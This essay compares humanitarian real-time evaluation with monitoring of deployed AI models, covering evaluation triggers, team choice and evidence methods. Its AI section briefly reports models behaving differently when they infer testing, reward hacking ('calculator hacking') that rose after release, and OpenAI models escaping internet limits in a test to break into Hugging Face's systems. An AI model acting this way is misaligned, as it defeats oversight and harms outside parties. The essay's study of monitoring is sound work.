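# Real-time evaluation in humanitarian crises as a model for monitoring deployed AI systems

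## Evaluation during a crisis and monitoring of AI in use

In a real-time evaluation (RTE), evaluators review a humanitarian relief operation while it is still running, so that the people in charge can change it. The idea dates from the early 1990s, and aid agencies have since used it after earthquakes and floods and in refugee emergencies. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a related task. Once a company has released a model, millions of people use it in ways that no test covered, and the company has to find out how the model behaves and correct it while people are still using it.

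The usual definition of an RTE comes from *Real-time evaluations of humanitarian action*, a 2009 guide by Cosgrave, Ramalingam and Beck for ALNAP, a learning network of aid agencies, donors and researchers. It defines an RTE as an evaluation whose primary objective is "to provide feedback in a participatory way in real time" to "those executing and managing the humanitarian response". Real time here means during the fieldwork, so the timescale is weeks rather than the seconds an engineer might expect. Between one and four evaluators visit the operation, discuss their emerging findings with the agency's country team, and hand over a report, or a substantial draft, before they leave. They must take account of the country team's views, but if they disagree, they may only need to record the disagreement.

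### What monitoring asks and what evaluation asks

Agencies also monitor their operations by continuously collecting data on chosen indicators, such as goods delivered, money spent and targets met. Managers use these data to see whether the work is following the plan. Evaluators check that too, but they also ask, in the words of Cosgrave and colleagues, "if the plans are appropriate". This matters because the indicators usually come from the plan. An agency can hit every target it set and still deliver the wrong thing, and its monitoring data may not show the problem.

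Take the earthquake that struck near Balakot in northern Pakistan on 8 October 2005. Cosgrave and colleagues put the toll at 75,000 dead and another 76,000 seriously injured, with heavy damage across 28,000 square kilometres. Suppose that an agency planned to hand out 20,000 tents before the winter. (The agency and its tents are hypothetical.)

| Activity | When | What it would ask | What the answer could change |
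| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | Every week from October 2005 | How many of the 20,000 tents have reached families, and how much money is left? | The pace of deliveries |
| Real-time evaluation | Mid-November 2005 | Will tents keep people alive at this altitude, and which villages has the agency missed? | The distribution now under way |
| Mid-term evaluation | Spring 2006 | What went well and badly in the emergency phase? | The rebuilding phase |
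| Ex-post evaluation | 2007 | Did the response meet people's needs, and at what cost? | The response to the next disaster |

The November date follows the advice in UNHCR's guidance, *Real-time humanitarian evaluations* (Jamal and Crisp, 2002). The UN refugee agency's guidance recommends starting work at headquarters at once but sending evaluators to the field only four to six weeks into an emergency, when they will be more useful and less in the way. An ordinary evaluation would struggle to meet that date. Its fieldwork also takes only two or three weeks, but according to Cosgrave and colleagues the whole process, from drafting the terms of reference (the document that sets the purpose, questions and timetable) to the final report, can take up to eight months.

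Speed matters because early choices are hard to undo. Cosgrave and colleagues think, for example, that RTEs might have flagged some of the problems with housing after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami if agencies had run them before starting to build. This claim can't be checked, since those evaluations did not happen, but the reasoning is plausible. If an agency has already laid foundations in the wrong place, a report two years later is of little immediate use.

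In *Real-Time Evaluation* (Humanitarian Practice Network, 2005), Maurice Herson and John Mitchell thought that RTE was closer to monitoring because its quick results change a programme in mid-course, and wondered whether evaluators had taken over some of the monitors' vocabulary. They have a point about the timing. But questioning the plan is part of evaluation, and it is the reason to send outsiders when the agency already has weekly figures. The speed also has drawbacks. In *From Real-Time Evaluation to Real-Time Learning*, Buchanan-Smith and Morrison-Métois (2021) note that RTEs usually look at how an operation is working, with little if any attention to its eventual impact, and that they may give up some rigour and depth.

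### From the Gulf crisis to the tsunami

UNHCR got the idea of real-time evaluation from a conventional evaluation of how well it had prepared for and responded to the 1991 Gulf crisis. The preliminary conclusions are dated 11 December 1991 (UN, 1991), and the full review followed in March 1992. The review recommended that UNHCR review operations in their initial phase, using staff and consultants "who are not burdened with operational responsibilities".

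Accounts differ on when real-time evaluation (RTE) began. Cosgrave and colleagues credit UNHCR with "some form of RTE" in Iraq in 1991. Jamal and Crisp describe the 1992 review as conventional, and the first RTE they list took place in 2000. Their account is probably the better one, because Crisp was the first author of the 1992 review. On that account, the proposal dates from 1992 and the method, under that name, from 2000.

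More than 800,000 people died in the Rwandan genocide of 1994 and almost two million became refugees within a few months, according to Aktion Deutschland Hilft, an alliance of German relief organisations. At the Danish government's suggestion, the international actors involved in the relief effort evaluated it jointly in 1995, in five studies. The evaluation was retrospective and came too late to help the refugees of 1994, but it changed the sector. A background paper by ALNAP traces several initiatives directly or indirectly to it, including Sphere and People in Aid, which worked on standards for agencies to apply to themselves.

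ALNAP also grew out of the Rwanda evaluation, which, by ALNAP's account, had left a sense that the system had failed and that agencies needed far more rigour in finding out what worked. At an ALNAP meeting in May 1997, Peter Walker of the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies restated a recommendation from the evaluation's follow-up group for a standing, independent capacity to monitor, analyse and report on progress. ALNAP itself became a membership network for learning, a milder role than that of an independent monitor.

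Criticism of UNHCR's performance in Kosovo in 1999 finally led to real-time evaluations. An internal plan of action in May 2000 called for rapid evaluations that would offer suggestions "while they can still make a difference". UNHCR's evaluation unit issued a provisional framework in June and soon after sent a team to the Sudan/Eritrea emergency. By 2002, missions to Angola, Pakistan, and Iran and Afghanistan had followed.

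Other agencies took up the method over the next few years, including the World Food Programme, UNICEF, CARE and Oxfam GB. Herson and Mitchell suggest they did so because conventional evaluations came too late to affect the operations they assessed and, because many agencies had weak institutional memory, did little for later ones either. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, which coordinates the UN agencies and their partners, tried joint RTEs after the Pakistan earthquake. By early 2009, Cosgrave and colleagues counted about ten international agencies that used RTEs regularly.

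Buchanan-Smith and Morrison-Métois pass on a count for the years 1999 to 2014: around 45 by UN agencies, 19 of them joint exercises, around 45 by non-governmental organisations and 11 by the Red Cross and Red Crescent. That makes about a hundred in fifteen years. The total depends on what one calls an RTE, and Jamal and Crisp were already complaining in 2002 that organisations had begun to put the label on any evaluation. (During the COVID-19 pandemic many agencies moved to a looser family of quick reviews, real-time learning.)

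### How an AI model reaches its users

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a program that a company trains on very large amounts of text and then trains further to respond usefully and safely. The company tests each new version and, if satisfied with the results, releases it to the public. The model is then deployed, meaning that people outside the development team are using it. The company monitors the model, makes adjustments and starts on the next version.

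AI models can follow one another within months. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied four successive deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, all between August 2025 and March 2026. They found that the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour often varied more during one deployment than from one model to the next. They add that changes OpenAI made along the way complicate this comparison. These included changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation.

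Tests before release are necessary and find many problems, but Williams and colleagues at OpenAI give three reasons why such tests cannot establish how a model will behave in use. The tests may be too narrow to cover the situations in which a new model goes wrong. Testers often choose prompts because they are difficult or likely to provoke failure, so the results give little idea of how often the failure will occur in ordinary conversations. Models also sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently.

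The number of requests a deployed model receives adds a further difficulty. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may answer safely throughout a small trial and still give out dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. A model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, so testing a prompt once can miss a rare failure. In the experiments in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), some prompts led to a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts.

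Williams and colleagues tried to predict, before a model's release, how it would misbehave in real use. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and after the release the same graders counted them in real use. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, this method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. In the cases where it could be compared with OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time and those tests were right 54% of the time.

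For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts of the rates themselves were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. One badly wrong forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. The rate in the rehearsal was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of the error to differences between the rehearsal and the live system, which better engineering might reduce.

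At a rate of 35.2 per 100,000, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen replies would miss the problem about seven times in ten, while ten million replies would contain about 3,500 cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem an "evaluation gap" between tests and the real world, and concludes that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model may fail.

So developers also need post-deployment monitoring: watching how a deployed model behaves, how people use it and what effects it has. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of information that it draws on, namely data on where companies have built a model into their products, data on how people use those products, and reports of impacts and incidents. (How much of this a developer can actually see is another matter.)

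*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study by the US standards institute NIST, uses "monitoring" for any type of measurement after deployment, including evaluation. Aid workers would separate the two, and their distinction is useful for reading the six categories into which the study sorts the field. The first is whether the system continues "to work as intended". Others concern steady service, security, compliance with rules, and the quality and transparency of the system for its users. These are mostly questions about whether the system performs to specification. Only the sixth, whether it promotes "human flourishing", clearly raises the question of whether the intention was good, and it is also the hardest to turn into an indicator.

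Here, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to it. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), separates these two cases. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health or rights, property, communities, the environment, or the running of critical infrastructure. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. Because the definition includes development, an incident can involve an unreleased model. In 2026, for example, OpenAI models got round limits on their internet access during an internal test and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

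### Why compare the two

A relief agency in the first weeks of a disaster and an AI developer in the first weeks of a release are in similar positions. Both have acted on plans made with poor information, because waiting for better information can also do harm, and both work at a scale where a small mistake affects many people. In both cases, the people who know most about the operation have the least time to think about it. UNHCR's guidance, quoted by Cosgrave and colleagues, says that an agency's own staff may be able to do the analysis but are "usually too burdened by the day-to-day management of the response". NIST's *New Report* (March 2026), which announced the American study, lists a similar barrier for AI, the need for human monitoring to keep up with rapid rollouts.

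However, aid workers have to hurry because of events such as earthquakes, whereas AI companies set much of their own pace, under pressure from one another. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that this competition discourages thorough evaluation. A visiting team with time to think would more obviously help overworked staff than a company that would rather not slow down.

People who work on AI oversight have borrowed from many other fields. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites aviation, nuclear power, drug safety and healthcare, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) draws on public health. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses clinical research and civil aviation as models, but acknowledges that they fit AI badly in some respects, because AI changes quickly and people disagree more about what to measure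 than about a clinical endpoint or the airworthiness of a plane. Both problems are reasons to look at relief work, where evaluators also assess operations that keep changing and have to argue about what counts as success.

The closest existing proposal is for embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer's offices with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for them, citing on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and food production. It focuses on developers' internal use of AI and largely leaves out models in public use.

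Evaluators of development aid have also written on closely related subjects. *Governing AI* (2026), by IDinsight, a research organisation that evaluates social programmes, argues that governments must keep evaluating the AI systems they deploy because those systems keep changing. *How AI evaluation works in practice* (Fuletra and You, 2026) is written for organisations that build, fund or deploy AI in public-facing services. *AI governance work needs much better monitoring* calls for better monitoring of the grants donors make for AI policy work, rather than of AI systems.

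Nobody appears to have proposed that AI developers use humanitarian real-time evaluation for their deployed models, and no AI company has tried it yet.

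## Deciding to evaluate: triggers, questions and team

An agency that wants evaluators in the field six weeks after an earthquake has to make most of the decisions before the earthquake. Afterwards, the managers who must approve an evaluation are busy with relief work, and normal consultation can take so long that the findings come too late to be useful. In *Desk Review of Real-Time Evaluation Experience*, a study for UNICEF of how seven agencies used the method, Sandison (2003) describes two non-governmental organisations that planned a real-time evaluation but ran out of time, either because the person planning it was already working on the emergency or because consultation took too long.

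### Triggers and the preparation behind them

Cosgrave and colleagues therefore advise agencies to agree on triggers, conditions that start an evaluation as soon as they occur. Some of these are changes in the crisis or in the programme that responds to it:

- The agency starts a large new response in a country where it has little or no experience.
- A programme suddenly grows, for example when large numbers of new refugees arrive at a camp that had been looking after a stable population.
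- A programme suddenly changes in kind, for example from development work to disaster relief.
- People worry that the agency is neglecting matters such as gender or the protection of civilians in the rush.
- Monitoring data show a warning sign, such as an unexplained jump in malnutrition or child mortality.

Other triggers are internal. The agency may be about to decide whether to expand or close a programme. Staff may keep arguing over something that only research can settle, such as whether refugees will go home at once or wait for the official repatriation. Or the agency may be trying something new, such as supporting host families who take in displaced people. Cosgrave and colleagues add that an ordinary review might be enough in some of these cases.

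Most of the conditions are open to interpretation, so a manager who does not want an evaluation can dispute whether a rise in child deaths is really unexplained or whether a response counts as large. The warning-sign trigger requires monitoring good enough to show the rise, and Sandison notes that poor monitoring and missing baseline data hamper many evaluations.

A trigger is also of little use without preparation. Senior managers must have agreed in principle that the agency will evaluate when the condition occurs, or they will still have to debate whether to do so. The evaluation office needs someone free to manage the work, draft terms of reference that it can adjust quickly, and a roster of evaluators who might be available. Field managers have to know that RTEs are agency policy and see some advantage in them, which according to Cosgrave and colleagues takes "constant advocacy" at annual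 meetings. Finally, the agency should have a standard process for following up the findings, and should decide who must answer the recommendations before they arrive.

### Automatic or on request

Agencies disagree about whether anyone should be able to stop an evaluation once a trigger occurs. In July 2009 the working group of the Inter-Agency Standing Committee moved joint RTEs from a pilot phase to regular use and decided that the country team, made up of agencies working in the affected country, should have no veto. The IA RTE Steering Group's *Inter-Agency Real Time Evaluation (IA RTE) of Emergency Humanitarian Operations* (2011) gives the detailed rules. A sudden disaster, or a long crisis that was rapidly getting worse, automatically triggered an evaluation if it affected more than a million people and the agencies jointly appealed to donors for more than 50 million US dollars.

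For other emergencies, the working group, a majority of the country team, the senior humanitarian official in the country or the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator could ask for an evaluation. The steering group then had to approve the request by a two-thirds majority, and its members had to offer money and a manager.

The automatic route did not guarantee an evaluation. In wars and other complex emergencies, the steering group only asked the Coordinator to discuss with agency heads whether to evaluate. This left managers the most discretion in conflicts, where an independent report is likely to be most awkward. Under a footnote, every automatic evaluation also depended on available money and staff until the group had consultants on standby.

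Krueger and Sagmeister (2014) reject automatic triggers altogether in *Real-Time Evaluation of Humanitarian Assistance Revisited*, a review of 44 evaluation reports. They argue that an RTE is useful only if the people responsible for the operation are willing to learn from it and act on it, have enough authority to change things, and run a programme flexible enough to change. The size of an appeal doesn't show whether these conditions are met, so an automatic trigger is "blind to demand and potential for change". Leaders and staff should agree early that an RTE is possible, and start one quickly when they need it.

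The World Food Programme sent its first real-time evaluation mission to Southern Africa with terms of reference written at headquarters, because there was no time to consult the regional and country offices. The agency felt that this considerably reduced the field's sense of ownership and harmed the evaluation. It adapted the terms for later missions after hearing from the field, so a bad start can be corrected. Cosgrave and colleagues, who favour triggers, also think that an evaluation without the field staff's support turns into an external review.

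The difficulty with waiting for requests is that they may not come. Sandison found no case in which a programme, country or regional manager had started an RTE. The method was still new in 2003, and Sandison points out that most of the agencies using it were centralised or had no permanent line of management to the field, so this is weak evidence about what managers would do today. But there are good reasons to expect the same pattern. A manager who knows that an operation is going badly has the most to lose from an evaluation, and a manager who doesn't know has no particular reason to ask for one. Krueger and Sagmeister themselves found that a failure, shortcoming or negative feedback had prompted only about 10% of the evaluations they reviewed. (The people receiving the aid may know very well that it is going badly, but they were not among those who could request a joint evaluation.)

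IFRC (2022), the international Red Cross and Red Crescent federation, has a compromise. It requires an RTE in the first three months of an emergency operation that meets any one of four conditions:

- it will last more than nine months;
- it plans to reach more than 100,000 people;
- its appeal is for more than 10 million Swiss francs;
- more than ten national Red Cross or Red Crescent societies have staff in the field.

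Senior managers can still decide against an evaluation, for instance because it would be unsafe, but they have to justify the decision and explain it to the main people concerned. Field staff can also request an RTE for an operation that meets none of the conditions.

This answers much of Krueger and Sagmeister's objection, since a manager can argue that nobody could use the findings. It also prevents an operation from going unevaluated just because nobody asked for an evaluation. Its weakness is that the managers who refuse an evaluation also write the justification, and nobody outside the management line has to accept it.

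The joint system has since moved towards evaluating on request. According to the IAHE Steering Group's *Inter-Agency Humanitarian Evaluations of Large Scale System-Wide Emergencies (IAHEs) Guidelines* (2014), the agencies ran joint RTEs between 2007 and 2012, then replaced them with Operational Peer Reviews. These were short internal reviews by colleagues, compulsory in Level 3 emergencies (the most serious category) and preferably held within 90 days. The agencies shared the reports among themselves but did not publish them online. A full independent evaluation also followed automatically, with a report 12 to 15 months after the emergency was declared.

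Four years later, both automatic triggers were gone. Under IASC's *Inter-Agency Humanitarian Evaluations Process Guidelines* (2018), the peer reviews, now called Peer Support Missions, take place when the agencies' emergency directors and the senior humanitarian official in the country request them. Each year, a steering group chooses which crises receive a full evaluation.

UNHCR still requires a review three months after it declares a Level 3 emergency, and the review is optional at Level 2 (UNHCR, *Real-Time Review*, 2024). But the regional bureau and headquarters divisions run this review, and UNHCR states that it is not an evaluation. The evaluation office has up to 15 months to do its own evaluation.

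Here the compulsory early review has survived by becoming internal, and the independent evaluators come too late to change the first months of the response. That may be a sensible way to get cooperation, but it gives up much of the reason for sending outsiders early. On balance, IFRC's rule of evaluating by default above a fixed size and making managers explain a refusal looks better than either extreme. The thresholds should not be too low, though. Sandison warned that using RTEs for every programme would tempt agencies to send less suitable people at worse times, and UNHCR estimated at the time that each one took a month of a staff member's work.

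### Choosing the questions

Once an agency has decided to evaluate, it adapts its draft terms of reference to the emergency. The terms should cover the questions, team and timetable, and name the people who will use the findings and the decisions that depend on them. They can also limit the number of recommendations, for example to the five or ten that would bring the greatest benefit for the least cost.

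Cosgrave and colleagues doubt that an RTE is worth attempting if field staff have not agreed to the terms of reference. Emails asking for comments often go unanswered, so the evaluation manager may have to visit. Agencies are often less thorough than this. More than half of the terms of reference that Sandison examined were still drafts.

The most common fault is asking too many questions. Cosgrave and colleagues suggest a limit of about 20 to 25, because that is how many topics an evaluator can cover in a typical interview, apart from a few opening and closing questions. Staying within this limit is especially hard in joint evaluations, since each agency adds its own questions. Each added question leaves less time for the others, and an RTE has no long analysis period afterwards in which evaluators can catch up.

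The evaluation manager can shorten the list by checking whether each question is relevant to the purpose of the evaluation, whether an RTE can answer it, whether the agency needs to know the answer, and whether the agency will be able to act on the answer now. If a question fails any of these checks, the manager should consider dropping it.

Take again the hypothetical agency that planned to hand out 20,000 tents after the 2005 earthquake in Pakistan. It is mid-November, and the evaluation is meant to improve the agency's work on shelter.

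| Question | Relevant? | Answerable? | Needed? | Can the agency act now? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which villages has the distribution missed? | Yes | Yes, from delivery lists, visits and interviews | Yes, families there may have no shelter | Yes, it can redirect lorries | Keep |
| How many lives will the tents save this winter? | Yes | No, the winter has hardly begun | | | Leave to the ex-post evaluation |
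| What kind of permanent house do families want? | Yes | Yes, from interviews | Yes, for the rebuilding | No, building cannot start until spring | Leave to the mid-term evaluation |

The second question is about impact, which many RTEs can't measure. Counting deaths prevented would require an estimate of how many people would have died without the tents, and a survey that takes more preparation than the timetable allows. The IA RTE Steering Group left impact and efficiency out of its standard questions because the necessary data don't exist so early. The evaluators could instead ask clinics and families whether people in tents are already falling ill from the cold, and the agency could respond with stoves and blankets.

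The third question is a less clear case. If the agency is going to order building materials in December, the question should stay, because the agency can act on the answer now.

The fourth test also has a more serious weakness. If someone proposes asking whether tents are the right shelter at this altitude, a manager who has already paid for 20,000 of them may reply that it is too late to act. That would remove the question least likely to come up in weekly monitoring. The evaluation manager should therefore make the final judgment about what the agency can still change.

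### Choosing the team

Evaluation teams usually have one to four people, and should be as small as possible early in a response because evaluators take up transport, beds and staff time that the relief operation needs. UNHCR at first sent one person, who could join field trips without displacing programme staff or asking for special transport. But one person could easily be overloaded and brought only one point of view, and UNHCR came to regard two as ideal.

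A pair can also combine an insider with an outsider, who can check each other's conclusions. A team this small cannot include a specialist in every sector, so its members must be able to judge several, from water supply to shelter. Cosgrave and colleagues think at least the leader should have managed relief operations and should understand the pressure on field staff.

An insider here is someone who works for the agency but not on the operation under review. Insiders know how the agency works and whom to ask, and they can leave for the field at short notice. Outsiders are less likely to share the agency's habits and assumptions, and readers may trust their criticism more, but they take longer to hire. IFRC advertises for at least two weeks, then shortlists, interviews and agrees a contract, and the whole process can take more than a month.

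Agencies have staffed their evaluation teams differently. Krueger and Sagmeister found that CARE, Oxfam, UNHCR and the World Food Programme, among others, sent their own experts, sometimes supported by consultants, while UNICEF and the Inter-Agency Standing Committee had consultants lead. IFRC usually has a consultant lead a team of Red Cross and Red Crescent staff. For joint evaluations, the IA RTE Steering Group required independent consultants, and its model budget of about 130,000 dollars covered two international and two national evaluators.

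Being an outsider is partly a matter of degree. All the agencies in Sandison's review looked for evaluators who already knew their work, even when they hired from outside. Sandison also warns that an evaluator close to events can adopt the prevailing beliefs of aid workers, which an employee and an experienced consultant may well share. Evaluators who present themselves mainly as a helpful resource may also end up having to prove their worth to the field team whose work they are supposed to judge.

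The need for speed affects the choice of team even more than these considerations. Cosgrave and colleagues offer a sample sheet for scoring candidates out of 100. Candidates can earn up to 35 marks for being available immediately and up to 15 for being available to present the findings afterwards, so availability accounts for half the marks. Knowledge of the local context earns at most five. The sheet is only an example, but it shows how much an agency may have to give up to get a team into the field on time.

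A roster reduces the problem, because the agency can check evaluators' competence in advance and then ask who is free. Good evaluators may be booked for six months or more, but some become available when a project falls through at the last minute. National evaluators can supply some of the missing local knowledge.

### From briefing to final report in five weeks

Cosgrave and colleagues give a sample timetable for a team with a leader and one other member:

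| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| Monday 9 March | The team receives its briefing in the country |
| Wednesday 11 March | It delivers an inception report, which explains how it will work, with a plan agreed with the country office |
| Monday 30 March | It presents its findings to the country team |
| Thursday 2 April | It submits a first draft of the report |
| Tuesday 7 April | The leader briefs headquarters |
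| Thursday 9 April | The leader briefs the regional headquarters |
| Monday 13 April | The team delivers the final report, revised after comments |

An accompanying table lists 36 "weeks" of work for the leader and 24 for the other member. These must be days, since 36 weeks is more than eight months and the dates span only five weeks.

The schedule is tight even when counted in days. The leader spends one day reading and one travelling before the briefing on 9 March. The remaining 34 days of work have to fit into the 36 calendar days from 9 March through 13 April, leaving two days off in five weeks. The leader spends eleven days on fieldwork at two sites, then has three days to write the draft, four to revise it, and six for travel and presentations at headquarters.

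Between the two site visits, the team spends two days in the capital giving its first feedback. If the team takes no days off, this begins around 19 March, more than three weeks before the final report. Staff can then start correcting problems, and can point out errors or gaps in the evaluators' analysis before the team visits the second site.

The timetable starts when the team is already in the country. If the disaster had struck six weeks earlier, on 26 January, an agency that took a month to recruit would have had less than two weeks to approve the evaluation and agree the terms.

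The IA RTE Steering Group's timeline starts with the disaster. The team begins its field visits after 26 days, and the last debriefing falls on day 81. The group calls these working days, but 81 working days would take about 16 weeks and exceed its target of 90 days. The group assumed it would have a roster of consultants on standby, which it did not yet have. Elsewhere, the same procedures allow two to three months between the trigger and the team's arrival in the field.

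## Gathering evidence and reporting back on the spot

An RTE team presents its conclusions before it leaves the field, so it has to analyse its notes as it travels, whereas an ordinary evaluation team can analyse them at home.

At the hypothetical tent agency in Pakistan, two evaluators arrive in mid-November to find out, among other things, which villages the distribution has missed.

### Interviews and the after-action review

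Most of the evidence comes from semi-structured interviews, in which the evaluator brings a list of topics but can change their order and wording to suit the person. An interview usually lasts 45 to 60 minutes and starts with an easy topic, such as the interviewee's role in the response, leaving contentious matters until the end. In the first weeks of an emergency, Cosgrave and colleagues suggest starting with the most important questions instead, since an urgent call may cut the interview short. They also think it can be worth interviewing people twice, because staff learn fast and may have changed their minds by the second week.

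Evaluators normally promise not to attribute remarks to anyone. This makes it easier for a storekeeper to criticise a manager, but readers can't check what people said. The report usually lists whom the team met and where it went, so readers can at least see how widely the team consulted.

The *Evaluation of Humanitarian Action Guide* (Buchanan-Smith, Cosgrave and Warner, 2016) cites research that found few new themes after six to twelve interviews with people from one fairly uniform group, or after three group discussions. These numbers apply to each group separately, so a team that interviews twelve managers may hear everything managers have to say and still not know what the drivers think.

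Some teams also hold an after-action review, a structured discussion in which staff look back on the operation so far. It takes half a day or more and has four questions:

1. What did we plan or expect?
2. What happened in fact?
3. What went well, and why?
4. What can we do better, and how?

The method comes from the military, which is why its first question is about the plan. Armies put great effort into planning, but relief workers tend to rely on their experience of earlier emergencies, so asking them about the plan may not produce much. Cosgrave and colleagues suggest asking people to write on dated cards what they expected at the start and what they expected after their view first changed in a major way. The cards are then placed on a wall along a timeline. People whose expectations changed have often learned something they haven't yet put into words.

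The fourth question is the hardest because people are afraid to criticise colleagues or expose their own mistakes. The facilitator can ask everyone to score the response out of ten and then ask what would have made it a ten. At the end, the group votes for the three most important lessons.

The rule for these meetings is "no attribution, no retribution". A visiting facilitator can't enforce it after leaving, and Buchanan-Smith and colleagues accept that the method needs an organisation that won't look for scapegoats later. Where staff don't trust their managers, private interviews are probably the better source.

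An after-action review is most useful early in the visit, because it gives the evaluators leads to follow. At the tent agency, the staff agree that the distribution has gone well. Then a driver mentions that the lorries always turn round at a certain bridge, and the evaluators make a note to find out whether the families above the bridge have tents.

### Going to see

Evaluators can start with documents, but there are too many to read them all. In the 16 weeks after the Pakistan earthquake, organisations posted thousands of documents on ReliefWeb, a humanitarian information site. Cosgrave and colleagues recommend using the regular updates from large donors to build a chronology, then filling it in from more detailed reports. The agency's own records are more useful for the question about the bridge. The delivery lists show that tents went to nine villages below the bridge and none to the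 five above it.

Observation has a larger role in an RTE than in most evaluations because the work is still going on, so evaluators can watch a distribution instead of asking people to remember it. Photographs help them show staff what they saw. Cosgrave and colleagues reproduce one from Mozambique of everything a family owned after a flood, nearly all of it donated. Evaluators used it to argue that poverty, rather than the flood, was the critical issue for many families. They may well have been right, but the photograph alone could not establish this, because a family that had lost good furniture in the flood would have owned the same few donated things.

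Evaluators often hold focus groups to hear from the people receiving aid. Five to twelve people of similar background discuss two to four topics for an hour or two. Men and women meet separately, as do displaced people and their hosts. Many participants are reluctant to call any aid useless. Cosgrave and colleagues suggest that if a group insists everything was equally useful, the facilitator should ask someone for a coin and offer one of lower value in exchange. The person will usually refuse, and the facilitator can then explain that two things can both be useful even if one is worth more.

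Researchers normally record such discussions and spend a day or more analysing each hour of recording. An RTE team can't do this, so the note-taker reads the notes back to the facilitator straight afterwards, and they settle any differences while both still remember what people said.

A poor choice of places to visit can spoil all of this work. Evaluators who are short of time tend to visit places near the road, and aid tends to be delivered to the same places. Buchanan-Smith and colleagues say the worst possible combination is an agency that hands out aid where it is convenient and evaluators who pick their interviewees in the same way, because it will look as if everyone received help. They advise seeking out people who live away from the road and talking to them without agency staff present. They also recommend deliberately choosing some unusual cases, such as mothers who dropped out of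 a feeding programme early.

Evaluators then check what they have heard against independent sources, a practice called triangulation. They can compare methods, for example by weighing the rations that a focus group has complained about. They can also compare the accounts of people whose position might affect their view, such as aid workers and recipients, or women and men. But three managers who say that the high villages have tents count as only one source if they all read it in the same situation report.

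### The chain of evidence

Cosgrave and colleagues recommend keeping a spreadsheet throughout the visit that links each issue to the evidence, the finding, the conclusion and the recommendation. The tent agency's evaluators might fill it in like this:

| Link | Meaning | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issue | A possible problem that the team decides to look into | Lorries stop at the bridge. Do families above it have tents? |
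| Evidence | What the team saw, heard, read or counted | The lists show no deliveries to the five villages above the bridge. In two of them, the evaluators see four tents among about 120 ruined houses. Men and women, in separate groups, say that nobody came to register them. The logistics manager says that lorries are too heavy for the bridge. |
| Finding | A factual statement that the evidence supports | In the two villages visited, almost no family has a tent. The agency has delivered none to the other three. |
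| Conclusion | A judgement drawn from one or more findings | Because the agency delivers only where lorries can go, it misses families who face the coldest nights. |
| Recommendation | What to do about it | By 10 December, the logistics manager should send tents to all five villages by mule. |

To test the chain, the team can start from the recommendation and ask at each step what supports it. Suppose the recommendation in the last row were "buy 3,000 more tents". Nothing in the table suggests that the agency is short of tents. Its tents are in a warehouse below the bridge, and 3,000 more would end up there too. Many readers would still accept the recommendation, because families have no tents and winter is coming.

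The evaluators could also go wrong at an earlier step. Concluding that staff were prejudiced against hill villagers would go beyond their findings, because the weak bridge explains the pattern just as well. If they had visited only the nine villages on the road, they would have found tents in all of them and never started this row of the spreadsheet.

The recommendation in the table above covers five villages, but the team has established only that families in two of them lack tents. The agency's lists record only its own deliveries, so someone else may have supplied tents to the other three.

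Cosgrave and colleagues give an example with a similar gap, from a disaster preparedness programme in India. Evaluators watched volunteers practise rescues. A trainer failed to tilt a patient's head back far enough, a third of the reef knots were actually granny knots, which are dangerous, and the most common method of resuscitation was out of date. The evaluators found that skills needed polishing, concluded that training needed quality control, and recommended setting this up within six months. The evidence for poor skills is good. But the outdated resuscitation method suggests a fault in the course itself, which checking that trainers teach it properly would not fix.

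The spreadsheet makes such gaps easier to spot, but it doesn't prevent them. Cosgrave and colleagues say that evaluators often find it easier to think of a finding first and then identify the evidence that led to it. That is probably true, but it is also how people come to collect only the evidence that supports their view. The spreadsheet could easily include a column for evidence against each finding.

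### What the evidence can support

Speed rules out most large surveys. Agreeing and testing a questionnaire, training interviewers and processing the answers would take longer than the team has in the field. Cosgrave and colleagues describe an evaluation after floods and a cyclone. Its terms of reference required a survey, so the team started on a questionnaire, but they gave up and held group meetings with more than 400 people at 16 sites instead. This was surely a better use of the time, but the people who come to a meeting are not a random sample, even when there are many of them.

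A small sample can reveal a problem but gives a poor estimate of how common it is. Suppose the evaluators could pick 12 families at random from the whole valley. If 20% of all families had no tent, the evaluators would have a 93% chance of meeting at least one of them. If 5% had none, the chance would be 46%. If six of the 12 had no tent, the 95% confidence interval for the whole valley would run from about 25% to 75%, which is too wide for deciding how many mules to hire. In practice, the evaluators choose whom to visit, so even these figures are optimistic.

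Two villages without tents are enough to disprove a claim that every village has them, but a dozen villages with tents would not prove it. An RTE that reports a serious problem may therefore have enough evidence after very few visits, while one that reports that all is well deserves more suspicion.

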